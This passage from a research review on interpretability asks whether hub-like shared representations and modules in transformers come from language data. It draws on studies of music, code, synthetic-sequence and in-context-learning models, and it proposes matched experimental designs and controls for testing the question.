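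### Music models that learned from notes

Aria is a better control. It has the architecture of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but it learned from piano music written as the pitch, start time and duration of each note. In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) tested it on Bach chorales. They stopped the music on the dominant, a chord that usually leads back to the home chord, or tonic. In major-key chorales, Aria continued to the tonic 87.5% of the time. Lowering one note of the dominant by a semitone reduced this to 51.4%.

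The original and altered chorales are minimal pairs, like the prompts used to find modules in language models. When the researchers copied the last token's activation from the altered version into the original, the effect was small up to layer 5 and grew from layer 6 onwards. Probes distinguished major from minor with up to 82.1% accuracy in the middle layers, and identified the key from 18 options with 65.5% accuracy in later layers. When the researchers steered Aria's activations from a major key towards the minor key with the same home note, 57% of continuations went to the minor tonic.

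The key is a good candidate for a hub because it affects almost every later note and is never given in Aria's input. But the study tested only one use of the key, choosing the next chord. A hub test would change the key once and check whether the melody, the bass and the final chord all change to match. It would also need an untrained copy of Aria for comparison, because a probe might recover the key just from which notes have occurred. The probe mostly confused keys that share the same notes, which is consistent with that possibility.

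Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, studied a similar task in two models. MuPT learned from music, while ChatMusician started as the language model LLaMA 2 and then trained on music. Both had to name the tonic chord that follows a dominant. For each prediction, the researchers traced the strongest connections between positions, keeping fewer than 6% of them. Cutting these connections removed most of both models' ability to name the chord, while cutting the same number of random connections had almost no effect. Most random connections are weak, so some of this difference is expected. Each prediction has its own set of connections, so the study didn't identify fixed components to compare between the models.

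MuPT and ChatMusician read music in ABC notation, a plain-text format. A piece in A major has "K:A" in its header, and the progressions in this study start on the tonic chord, so the correct answer, the letter A, has already appeared at least twice. Copying could explain some of the models' success.

| Model | What it learned from | How language can get in |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | Audio with written descriptions | Text encoder |
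| YuE2 | Songs | Lyrics and style descriptions |
| ChatMusician | Ordinary text, then music as text | Weights from a language model |
| MuPT | Music as text | Written labels, such as the key |
| Aria | Notes as pitch, time and duration | No obvious route |

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studies music features in the codecs that compress audio for a generator, rather than in a transformer. It links features of the compressed audio to pitch, loudness and timbre, and tracks these properties as a text-to-music model generates a piece. The method shows when a property appears, but not which parts of a transformer produce it.

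### From music to Spanish

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, an older study, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) compared music, code and language without looking inside the networks. They trained each recurrent network (an LSTM) on one kind of sequence and tested it on Spanish. Before testing, they froze the recurrent layers and let only the word vectors adapt to Spanish, so any ability the layers had to connect words had to come from the original data. They also numbered the words of each corpus separately, so shared spellings couldn't help.

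They measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 100 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| Training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Matching pairs of numbers, nested | 171 |
| Matching pairs of numbers, not nested | 170 |
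| Java code without comments | 139 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Training on music almost halved the perplexity compared with training on random words, although the music corpus had only 23 million tokens and the random corpora had 100 million. The recurrent layers must have learned something from piano music that is useful for Spanish.

The number pairs show why this isn't evidence of the same internal organisation. In the nested corpus, pairs close in reverse order, as in 5 8 8 5, so a network can predict which number will close next by remembering the most recent open one. In the other corpus, pairs can cross, as in 5 8 5 8, so a network has to track each number separately. The best prediction strategies differ, yet both corpora prepared the networks equally well for Spanish. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky add that the networks trained on nested pairs may still have learned to represent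 nesting.

The useful part could be as simple as looking back for a related token, which requires neither a hub nor modules. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky left transformers to future work. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports that training on music also helps language models that have attention layers, and attributes the benefit to the transferred attention weights. But two models could use attention in similar ways and still represent concepts along different directions.

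### The same programs in three forms

Code transferred better than music, but source code contains many English words. Compiling the code removes most of them. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used compiled code for the most closely matched comparison so far between transformers trained on language and on code.

The study used five training corpora: simple English stories, Python files, functions in the programming language C, and the same C functions as assembly and as machine code. Assembly lists a processor's instructions in readable form, and machine code encodes them as bytes, which Parra wrote out as hexadecimal text. For example, the assembly instruction "pushq %rbp" becomes "55" in machine code. Each of the 2.8 million C functions appears in all three forms, so those three corpora contain the same programs written in different ways.

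Parra trained five copies of GPT-2 small on each of the five corpora, with a different random seed for each copy. All 25 models used the same training recipe and tokeniser, which Parra built from equal samples of the corpora. Three untrained copies served as the baseline.

The outcome measure was a brain score, as in the comparison with protein models. Code models are known to have positive brain scores, and one explanation is that they learn abstract structure that code shares with language. If so, Python should score highest, followed by C, assembly and machine code. The table gives correlations averaged over all 12 layers, which Parra didn't adjust for noise in the scans.

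| Brain dataset | Untrained | Average of code models | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (reading sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (reading sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (reading word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

English training gave a clear advantage over code on the first two datasets and no reliable advantage on the others. The code models scored about as well as untrained ones, so a positive score for a code model doesn't mean that training on code helped. Every English model also beat every untrained one on the first two datasets, but with only three untrained copies, this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

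The full predicted order didn't appear at any layer on any dataset. On Pereira-243, the three forms of the C programs followed it, with average scores of 0.079 for C, 0.071 for assembly and 0.060 for machine code, but Python scored below C. On the other three datasets in the table, machine code scored highest among the code models.

Every model trained on about 490 million tokens, but this matching has a flaw that affects these comparisons. A function takes more tokens in assembly than in C, so the C models trained on their whole corpus once, while the machine-code models covered 61% of theirs and the assembly models 35%. The Python models trained almost seven times on a much smaller corpus, and most of its files were duplicates.

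Like the protein comparison, this one didn't measure a hub or modules. Parra also trained models on stories with the words of each sentence in random order. Their brain-likeness scores were not detectably lower than those of models trained on normal stories, even though a model could hardly learn to follow a chain of reasoning from such text. In another test, Parra updated only the code models' token vectors. Training these on English raised the models' scores by an average of 0.028, compared with 0.002 for the same amount of training on their own code. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the models represent English words at the input, however their later layers are organised.

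On the English sentences, activations in the machine-code models varied along only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 in the English models and over 60 in the untrained ones. Yet the five machine-code models agreed with one another almost as closely as the English models did (0.86 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is identical), so finding the same structure with every random seed doesn't show that the structure is rich. Because the machine-code models weren't trained on English, a test for a hub in them should use machine code as the input.

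### English left in code

Programmers choose names such as "open_file" and "user_age", so a model trained on source code sees a lot of English. In Parra's Python corpus, which has no comments, names and quoted text make up 23% of the characters. About 6% of the C functions still have comments. Assembly has no comments, but it repeats the names of nearly all the C functions. Each of these three corpora contains at least 98% of the distinct words in the Pereira sentences, while the machine code contains 1%.

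Replacing every name with a made-up one would be simpler than compiling, but it would remove less. Parra replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in the English stories this way, using the same replacement each time a word appeared. The brain scores stayed about the same, perhaps because the new words still occurred together in the same patterns as the originals. In code, the replacement for "file" would still appear near the replacements for "open" and "close". Compiling removes variable names and many other traces of the programmer's choices. In the corpus, 27% of the machine-code entries are duplicates, although no two C functions are identical.

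The leftover English seems to have had little effect on brain scores, since nearly all the words appeared in the Python models' training data and those models still scored no better than untrained ones. It could matter more in a search for a hub, because a model might learn a direction for "file" from variable names much as a language model learns it from sentences.

Parra released the trained models, so other researchers could apply the hub and module measures to them. The models share a tokeniser with about 50,000 tokens, which avoids the mismatch in vocabulary size between language and chess models. But hexadecimal text uses very few of those tokens, and the J-lens vectors for the rest would mean little in a machine-code model. The models are also the size of GPT-2 small, in which neither measure detected much structure. Larger models trained on the same corpora would give a fairer test.

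## Synthetic sequences with chosen statistics

Compiling a C program removes most of its English, but it also lengthens the program and changes how often each token occurs. If models trained on the two versions had different internal structure, any of these changes could be the reason. Synthetic sequences largely avoid this problem because the researcher can change one property at a time. The researcher also knows which computations the correct answers require.

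The best-developed experiments of this kind concern in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input. Although this ability is not a hub or a module, researchers have also asked whether it comes from the transformer, from language, or from something else.

### A property of language without any language

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has 20 examples of each of 1,623 characters from various alphabets. Each sequence had eight images, with a numeric label after each, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. In most experiments a character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore memorise the labels in its weights, or find the same character earlier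 in the sequence and copy its label.

The researchers varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. Text is bursty. A surname, for example, may occur ten times in one article and never in the next thousand. In a bursty training sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. Another character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers chose the images at random.

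Two tests showed which strategy the model had learned. The first used two characters that were absent from training and randomly labeled them 0 and 1, so the model could only infer the correct label from the examples in the sequence. The second kept the training labels, but the character in the ninth image did not appear in the first eight, so the model had to recall its label from training.

Burstier training data produced more in-context learning and less memorisation. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also became stronger when each character had several possible labels but kept one of them within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document.

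In these experiments every character was equally common overall. Word frequencies in text are much more uneven, and roughly follow Zipf's law:

probability of the item with rank x ∝ 1 / x^α

When the exponent α is 0, all items are equally common. When α is 1, the most common item appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. The model learned only in context at α = 0, and mostly memorised common characters when α was high. At α = 1, it memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones in context. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and say the best value may depend on the training setup.

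The training data contained no words or grammar, but its text-like statistics still produced in-context learning, an ability for which language models are known. This is possible because gradient descent reinforces whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the symbols mean anything. Looking back at earlier characters lowers the loss if the ninth character usually appeared among them, and memorising is slow if there are thousands of rare characters.

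An explanation based on the statistics of language makes a weaker claim than one based on language itself. If a chess model and a language model both had a hub, some statistic common to games and text could be the cause. The relevant statistics may also be hard to see in individual tokens. Evo 2 seems to learn in context although DNA has only four letters, perhaps because rare combinations of letters play the same role as rare words.

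Even burstiness combines several properties. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often an earlier token recurs from how reliably the same token follows it when it does, and notes that Chan's bursty sequences increased both. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form later when contexts are longer, and suggests that burstiness may help by bringing related items closer together.

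### Recurrent networks on the same data

Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network on these sequences, with as many layers as the transformer and a similar number of parameters. Neither did better than chance at in-context learning in any run, so they concluded that both the data and the architecture matter.

In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the test with thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs. When at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, all three recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs, contradicting the earlier result, but they still failed in the average run. No architecture learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty. Attention therefore isn't necessary for in-context learning, but it makes success much more likely. The same could be true of a hub, so a few failed runs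 with a different architecture wouldn't prove that a hub requires attention.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, offer an explanation for a newer family of recurrent designs, state space models such as Mamba. These models have a gate that gradually weakens the influence of earlier tokens. The researchers analysed a simplified model that learns labels for P fixed items. In each sequence, every label has a probability ε of being flipped, and the model has to give the label as it appears there. If a fraction α of an item's signal remains when the model needs it, then at the start of training

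growth of retrieval / growth of memorisation = Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

With 100 items and 10% of labels flipped, the two grow equally fast when α is about 0.1. A gate that keeps 90% of the signal at each position reduces α to this level after about 22 positions, so the model starts by memorising anything it would have to retrieve from farther back. It eventually learns to retrieve these items too, but this can take an extremely long time. An architecture can therefore delay an ability it supports, and a researcher who stops training early could wrongly conclude that the architecture doesn't support it.

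### Abilities that fade

Longer training can also remove in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on similar image sequences for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as the original experiments. In-context learning appeared, then slowly gave way to memorised labels while the training loss continued to fall. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the whole process. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for the length of the training runs.

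The study didn't test large language models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the many rare words in text may explain why nobody had documented such a loss in these models.

The variety of training tasks also matters. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers trained on only a few tasks memorised them immediately. With a moderate number, they first found a general solution and later memorised the tasks. With many tasks, they often kept the general solution. These tasks were variants of one type of problem, which is a narrower kind of diversity than the kind that might produce a hub. Still, a model could have a hub for part of its training and lose it later, and a single measurement at the end would miss this.

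*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines how one strategy replaces the other in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the final strategy, the model had memorised which label belonged to the last character, but it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the sequence. In both strategies, heads in the second layer found the correct label and copied it to the output. The change took place in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

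To confirm this, the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training. Versions from after the initial phase behaved much as they had with their own second layer. The researchers also trained new networks on data that could only be solved in context. These networks learned very slowly from scratch but quickly when they started with the fully trained second layer.

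The same heads can therefore serve two strategies, although those strategies compete in the first layer. A shared head still doesn't qualify as a hub, because both strategies perform the same task and the researchers transplanted weights rather than swapping the contents of a representation.

In-context learning did not fade in either the small network or a 12-layer transformer when the matching example in the sequence was exactly the same image as the last one. A small change in the data can therefore determine which internal strategy persists, even when the task and architecture stay the same.

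### Specialisation in networks with several tasks

Experiments that train networks on several tasks come closer to testing for modules. Han and colleagues cite the multi-task recurrent networks of Yang and colleagues and the face and object networks of Dobs and colleagues, both of which developed specialised groups of neurons.

These results also weaken the biological explanation that modules exist to save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task reduces that use. The training objectives of artificial networks normally don't penalise energy use, so specialisation doesn't depend on such a penalty.

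However, faces and objects also look different, so neurons could specialise because of the input as well as the task. A neuron can also be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. Saha and colleagues found that the activation function can determine whether single neurons look modular. A clearer test would use the same inputs for every task and control which intermediate results the tasks share.

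### Pretraining on brackets and simple algorithms

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on generated sequences such as matching brackets, copied strings, lists with repeated items removed, and a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule updates a row of zeros and ones. They then copied all or some of the weights into new models, which they trained on retrieval, arithmetic and sorting.

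Transferring only some of a model's pretrained weights sometimes worked much better than transferring all of them. After pretraining on copied strings, transferring all the weights led to 18.8% accuracy on a retrieval task, while transferring only the attention weights led to 99.0%. The MLP layers had apparently learned something that interfered with retrieval. For addition with the digits in reverse order, the MLP weights were more useful than the attention weights.

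The researchers also combined attention layers from a model that had learned to remove repeated items with MLP layers from one that had learned the cellular automaton. After further training, the combined model averaged at least 80% on each of the four tasks they report. The same attention layers with random MLP layers averaged only 54% on reversed addition.

Shinnick and colleagues call these structures modular because they can be transferred separately. Han and colleagues found modules in a different sense. Attention and MLP layers are separate parts of every transformer, and both may be necessary for every task. Shinnick and colleagues' experiment also measured how useful the weights were as a starting point for further training, not which neurons the finished model depended on.

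*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Brief training on generated sequences let the models reach the same loss with 55% of the usual natural-language data, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics text. The useful weights were mainly in the attention layers for pure code and in the MLP layers for natural language.

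Jiang and colleagues ran two controls in small models. Shuffling the tokens within each generated sequence removed the benefit of pretraining, so token order matters, not just token frequency. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer also greatly reduced accuracy, so pretraining did more than give the weights a better overall scale. Some structure that helps with language can therefore develop before a model sees any language. But they didn't test whether several computations share a representation, so this structure may not be a hub.

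### Twelve tasks with a known answer

A test for hubs and modules could use twelve tasks with the same inputs. Each sequence would contain a task marker, three numbers from 0 to 12 called a, b and c, and an answer. The model would first add a and b to get an intermediate result s, wrapping around at 13 so that 5 + 9 = 1, and then look up the answer for s and c in a table. Each task would have its own table, filled at random except that no answer repeats within a row or column.

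The researcher would train separate models on three versions of the data, which differ only in how s depends on a and b.

| Version | Intermediate result | Expected hub | Expected modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | a + b in every task | One format for s, which all twelve tasks read | None for computing s; possibly one for each table |
| Grouped | a + b in four tasks, a + 2b in four, a + 3b in four | At least one format within each group, possibly one for all | Three groups of neurons for computing s |
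| Private | a + kb in task k | None needed | Up to twelve small groups of neurons |

The numbers and answers would be equally common in all three versions. Memorising all 26,364 possible prompts would require much more storage than computing s first, because the tables have only 2,028 entries. Good accuracy on prompts left out of training would show that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

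To look for a hub, the researcher would use one task to find the vector that changes s from 1 to 4, averaging over many values of a and b so that the vector doesn't encode them. They would then add this vector in the other eleven tasks on prompts where s is 1. If the model then gives the answer listed for s = 4 in each task's own table, it uses the same representation of s in all twelve tasks.

The same test would be especially informative in the private version, where each intermediate result has only one use and, under Nanda's argument, the model would gain little from a common format. If the vector still worked in all twelve tasks, the architecture or the optimiser could produce a common format without any need for it. If it worked only in the shared version, the result would support the idea that reuse creates a hub.

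Ablation would show which tasks depend on each part. Removing all information about s from the shared model should reduce accuracy to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, on every task. Removing c should have the same effect, so a drop in accuracy on every task isn't enough to identify a hub. The swap test is still needed to show that the tasks use the same representation of s.

In the grouped model, removing the neurons that compute a + b should damage four tasks and leave the other eight mostly intact. Removing the directions that carry s might damage only those four tasks or all twelve. If removing the directions damages all twelve tasks, while removing any one group of neurons damages only four, the model has modules connected through a hub. This would be a small version of the organisation that the two sets of results from language models suggest.

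The J-lens would probably miss this hub. For a fixed s, each possible answer occurs exactly once as c runs from 0 to 12, so a direction for s would have no consistent average effect on any token. Adding a task whose answer is s would give that direction a consistent effect. Comparing models trained with and without that task would show how much the J-lens depends on a model having to output its intermediate results.

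The private version is harder because the model has to compute twelve different sums instead of one, so all three models should reach the same accuracy before the researcher compares them.

### Built-in structure and small models

The main weakness of this control is that the designer can build in the structure that the measures later find. In the shared version, the designer makes one result useful in twelve tasks. A hub there would show that transformers can reuse such a result and that the measures can detect the reuse, but not that sharing is as useful in text or chess. A hub in the private version, or no hub in the shared version, would be more surprising.

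Researchers could also vary the number of groups from one to twelve and check whether sharing changes gradually. The person who measures the models shouldn't know which version each one learned. Otherwise they might keep changing which layers or neurons they measure until the expected number of groups appears.

The tasks would also be unusually easy to separate, because a marker at the start identifies each one, and text rarely has such markers. Replacing them with clues spread through the sequence would make the test more realistic, but the researcher would know less about how the model solves the tasks.

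Scale is harder to correct for. Chan's 12-layer transformer had about 830,000 parameters, and the smallest model in which Han and colleagues found modules had nearly 30,000 times as many. A small network may reuse neurons across tasks because it has few of them, while a larger one may be able to use separate neurons for each task.

In the 2023 experiments on fading, wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer, apparently because the two strategies competed less for space in the residual stream. The twelve-task models should therefore be trained at several widths. If a hub appears only in the narrowest models, lack of space would explain it better than the usefulness of sharing.

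## Training a matched set of models and interpreting the result

To find out why language models have a hub or modules, researchers have to compare models trained on text with models trained on something else. Running the same tests on published models, such as Llama, ProGen2 and a chess GPT, would not isolate the effect of training data, because these models also differ in many other ways.

The problem arises even among language models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *small models have a global workspace*, applied the J-lens to two GPT-2 models from 2019 and three Qwen3 models from 2025, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Each question required an unstated intermediate fact, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The experimenter swapped this fact for another in questions that the model had answered correctly. The swap changed the top answer in none of the 22 questions for the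 GPT-2 models and in 38–49% of the questions for each Qwen3 model.

Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 9% of all the questions correctly and GPT-2 medium answered 17%, yet swaps worked on 3 of 8 questions in the Qwen3 model and none of 15 in GPT-2 medium. But the data, the architecture and the tokeniser all changed between 2019 and 2025, and the post acknowledges that its results don't show which of these changes matters. Comparing Qwen3 with a chess model would add several more differences.

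### The confounds

| Difference between models | False conclusion it can produce | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A small chess model has no hub, so a hub seems to require language | Train all models at the same sizes, including one at which a text model passes the tests |
| Amount of data | A protein model that saw few sequences has weak modules, so proteins seem unable to produce them | Use the same number of tokens and the same number of passes through the corpus |
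| Vocabulary | The J-lens has fewer tokens to work with, so the hub looks smaller | Use vocabularies of similar size, or directions that don't depend on tokens |
| Objective | A masked protein model differs from a next-token language model, and the proteins get the credit | Use the same objective for every model |
| Attention direction | A model that sees both sides of each position carries less information forward, which looks like a property of its data | Let every model attend only to earlier positions |
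| Shape and training settings | One domain suits the chosen depth or dropout better, so its structure looks clearer | Repeat the comparison with a second shape and second settings |
| Competence | A model that has barely learned chess has no hub, so chess seems not to need one | Compare models that have made similar progress in their own domains |

Some of these remedies are harder to apply than they look. In the machine-code study, for example, models trained on the same number of tokens made different numbers of passes over their data. Researchers can avoid this by removing duplicates and then cutting every corpus to the same number of tokens.

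Shrinking the language model's vocabulary is easier than enlarging the game model's, because a game would never use most of the extra tokens. A character-level language model has about as many tokens as Othello-GPT. If the hub measures detect a hub in an ordinary language model but not in the character-level one, a small vocabulary is enough to keep the measures from detecting one.

The best shape for a transformer also depends on the domain. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that the best ratio of residual stream width to number of layers was about 10 for images, video and mathematics problems, and about 100 for text. A 12-layer model would therefore be about 1,200 wide for text and about 120 wide for the other domains, so any single shape gives one domain an advantage.

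### Matching competence across domains

There is no common scale for how well a model has learned English and how well it has learned a board game like chess or Othello. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the correct token, and it can't be compared directly between models with different vocabulary sizes. Guessing evenly gives a loss of 10.8 with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens but 4.1 with Othello-GPT's 61. A model with a loss of 3.8 has therefore learned a good deal if it was trained on English, but almost nothing if it was trained on Othello.

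Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, faced this problem with a transformer that generates jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They defined the learnable window:

W = ln V − H

Here V is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the data, the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The window was far smaller for jets than for language, and even small jet models had learned most of what there was to learn. A jet model and a language model of equal size could therefore be at very different stages of learning.

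This suggests measuring a model's progress as the share of the window it has covered:

progress = (starting loss − model's loss) / (starting loss − best loss)

The starting loss can come from an untrained model, and the best loss from the best known predictor. The table gives an example with invented losses.

| | Text | Board game |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.8 | 4.1 |
| Predictor that knows only how common each token is | 7.4 | 4.0 |
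| Model under study | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Best known predictor | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Progress from the untrained model | 88% | 85% |
| Progress from token frequencies | 78% | 84% |

The text model is ahead on the first measure of progress and behind on the second. Measuring from the untrained model includes the text model's progress in learning that "the" is common, which a network can learn without a hub. Measuring from token frequencies is therefore better here, although it assumes that everything a model learns beyond them is equally relevant to a hub.

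The best possible loss is easy to calculate for some domains. In random Othello games, a position with eight legal moves has a minimum loss of ln 8, or about 2.1, and averaging over positions gives the minimum for the whole corpus. For images and video, Henighan and colleagues estimated the minimum loss by fitting a curve to the losses of increasingly large models. They had to assume that, with unlimited data, an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly. They couldn't get a meaningful estimate for natural language, even with results from the largest language models of the time.

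Using the best known predictor instead assumes that research has come equally close to the limit in both domains. If someone built a text model with a loss of 2.3, the table's figure for its text model would fall from 78% to 71%, even though that model had not changed.

Other scales replace one of these assumptions with another. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) divides a model's excess loss, the amount above the minimum, by the excess loss of a similar model at a reference scale. A result of 0.25 means the model has removed three-quarters of the reference model's excess loss. The ratio measures competence across domains only if the reference models are equally weak.

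Dividing the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size requires no estimate of the minimum loss, but it corrects less. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that the divided loss predicted benchmark scores well across three versions of one image tokeniser, while the raw loss explained almost none of the variation. The division didn't make losses comparable across different tokeniser designs, so it probably wouldn't make them comparable between text and chess.

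Models can also reach the same overall performance by learning different things. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sizes of GPT-2 at equal performance rather than after equal training. The two were good and bad at the same kinds of grammar, with a correlation above 0.9. A model that only counted sequences of five words had different strengths, even when its overall accuracy matched theirs.

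Small differences in loss near the minimum may matter too. Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept getting better at recognising objects after fine-tuning, even when their loss was close to its minimum. If a hub helps mainly with a few difficult predictions, two models with almost equal average losses could have different hubs. The average is an especially poor guide for models trained by distillation, which teaches one model to imitate another. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) ranked small language models by their mean, median and 95th-percentile losses. The three rankings agreed on 92% of pairs of models trained without distillation, but only 41% of pairs of distilled models.

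Researchers should therefore also match accuracy on the tasks that the hub tests use. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) puts accuracies on a common scale by correcting for chance:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rescaling accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 turns both 75% with two options and 62.5% with four into 0.5. This assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly, and it can't equalize the difficulty of a chess puzzle and a question about a story. Han and colleagues nearly matched accuracy across four domains within one model, with averages between 81% and 85%. The LessWrong post found no questions that all five of its models answered correctly.

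Matching models on competence can also hide a real effect. Suppose training on text produces a hub, which improves the model's predictions. A researcher who stops training the text model early to match a weaker chess model might stop before the hub forms. It is safer to save checkpoints throughout training and compare the models twice, once after equal training and once at equal progress. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) similarly tests an add-on for language models by comparing each modified model with two ordinary models, one of the same size and one with the same loss.

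### A factorial design

Even when the models match in these respects, their training data can differ in two important ways: whether it is language, and how many kinds of computation it requires. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by training models on all four combinations of language or non-language data with few or many kinds of computation.

The language data could be short English stories, each followed by questions about where the characters are and what they are holding. The non-language data could be chess games, each followed by questions in coded symbols about the position. Each kind of data has a low-diversity version with one kind of question and a high-diversity version with twelve. Many of the twelve depend on the same facts, because without shared facts, training would do little to encourage a hub. All four corpora contain the same number of questions.

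Researchers would train several models on each corpus and give each a hub score, such as the share of swaps that change the answers to several kinds of question correctly. All the trained models have to face the same battery of tests, adapted to their domain, with any unfamiliar question format taught in the same brief way. Here are some invented average scores, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | High diversity | Low diversity | Average |
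|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Non-language | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Average | 8.5 | 3 | |

Untrained models score 1. The language effect is the average difference between the rows, ((9 − 8) + (3 − 3)) / 2 = 0.5. The diversity effect is the average difference between the columns, ((9 − 3) + (8 − 3)) / 2 = 5.5. In this example, task diversity explains most of the variation among the trained models, and language makes little difference.

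Even the low-diversity models score 2 points above the untrained baseline, so training on either kind of data produces some sharing. Diversity and data type may also interact, because greater diversity adds 6 points for language and 5 for games. Language might help only when there are many tasks, or the extra point could be noise.

Comparing Claude with Othello-GPT is roughly like comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. Those two cells differ by 6 points, and a researcher who had only the models in them might attribute the whole difference to language.

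Other patterns of scores would have different explanations. The scores in this table are also invented.

| Language, high | Language, low | Non-language, high | Non-language, low | Untrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Something about text produces a hub, even for a narrow task |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | A hub requires both text and varied tasks, or the chess questions share too few facts |
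| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | The cause is something all the trained models have in common, such as the architecture, objective or optimiser |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | The structure exists before training, or the measure finds a hub in anything |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The models are too small, or the measure is too weak |

The design's main weakness is that researchers can't make English as narrow as a game. Even a model that answers only one kind of question has to handle grammar, names and events to predict the story. If the low-diversity language model scored higher than the low-diversity chess model, this remaining diversity could explain the difference.

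The same design works for modules, with a baseline for neuron overlap. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), which tracks how modules form during training, measured 4.2% overlap between closely related tasks after the first training step, compared with the 1% expected from random selection. The paper reports all later overlaps as multiples of that 4.2%, so it doesn't count the initial overlap as learned.

### Seeds and thresholds

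A single model can yield thousands of J-lens vectors and be tested on thousands of prompts, but all these measurements come from one training run. Treating them as independent observations would make a quirk of that run look like a reliable effect. The unit of replication is the trained model, so each cell of the design needs several models trained with different random seeds.

Suppose there are five models in each cell and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for each effect is then the estimate plus or minus about 0.95 points. The interval runs from 4.6 to 6.4 for diversity and from −0.4 to 1.4 for language, so the experiment would show that diversity matters but not whether language adds anything. Making the intervals half as wide would take about four times as many models.

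Giving models the same seed doesn't always match them. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, the add-on drew random numbers before training began, so models with the same seed trained on different parts of the data depending on whether they had the add-on. Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order prevents this. Michaelov and colleagues could give three architectures the same text in the same order. This is impossible when the corpora differ, but one model from each cell of the experiment can still start from the same weights if the vocabularies are the same size.

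More seeds can't make up for a narrow choice of data. Training twenty models on chess with different seeds gives a precise estimate for chess, but chess may be an unusual game. A claim about non-language data in general requires several corpora, such as games, music and proteins, and a claim about language requires several kinds of text.

Before seeing the results, researchers should also decide how to measure a hub or modules, including which layers to use, the neuron cutoff, the source of candidate directions and the score that counts as a hub. These choices can matter a great deal. In *Pre-carved Niches*, two methods of selecting neurons produced lists with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.28. Parra avoided choosing a favourable layer by deciding in advance to average over all twelve. The LessWrong post set thresholds for its four tests before collecting most of its data and recorded where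 it departed from the plan.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a model known to contain the structure that a test is supposed to find. If the test fails to find the structure in that model, a negative result in another model is only weak evidence that the structure is absent.

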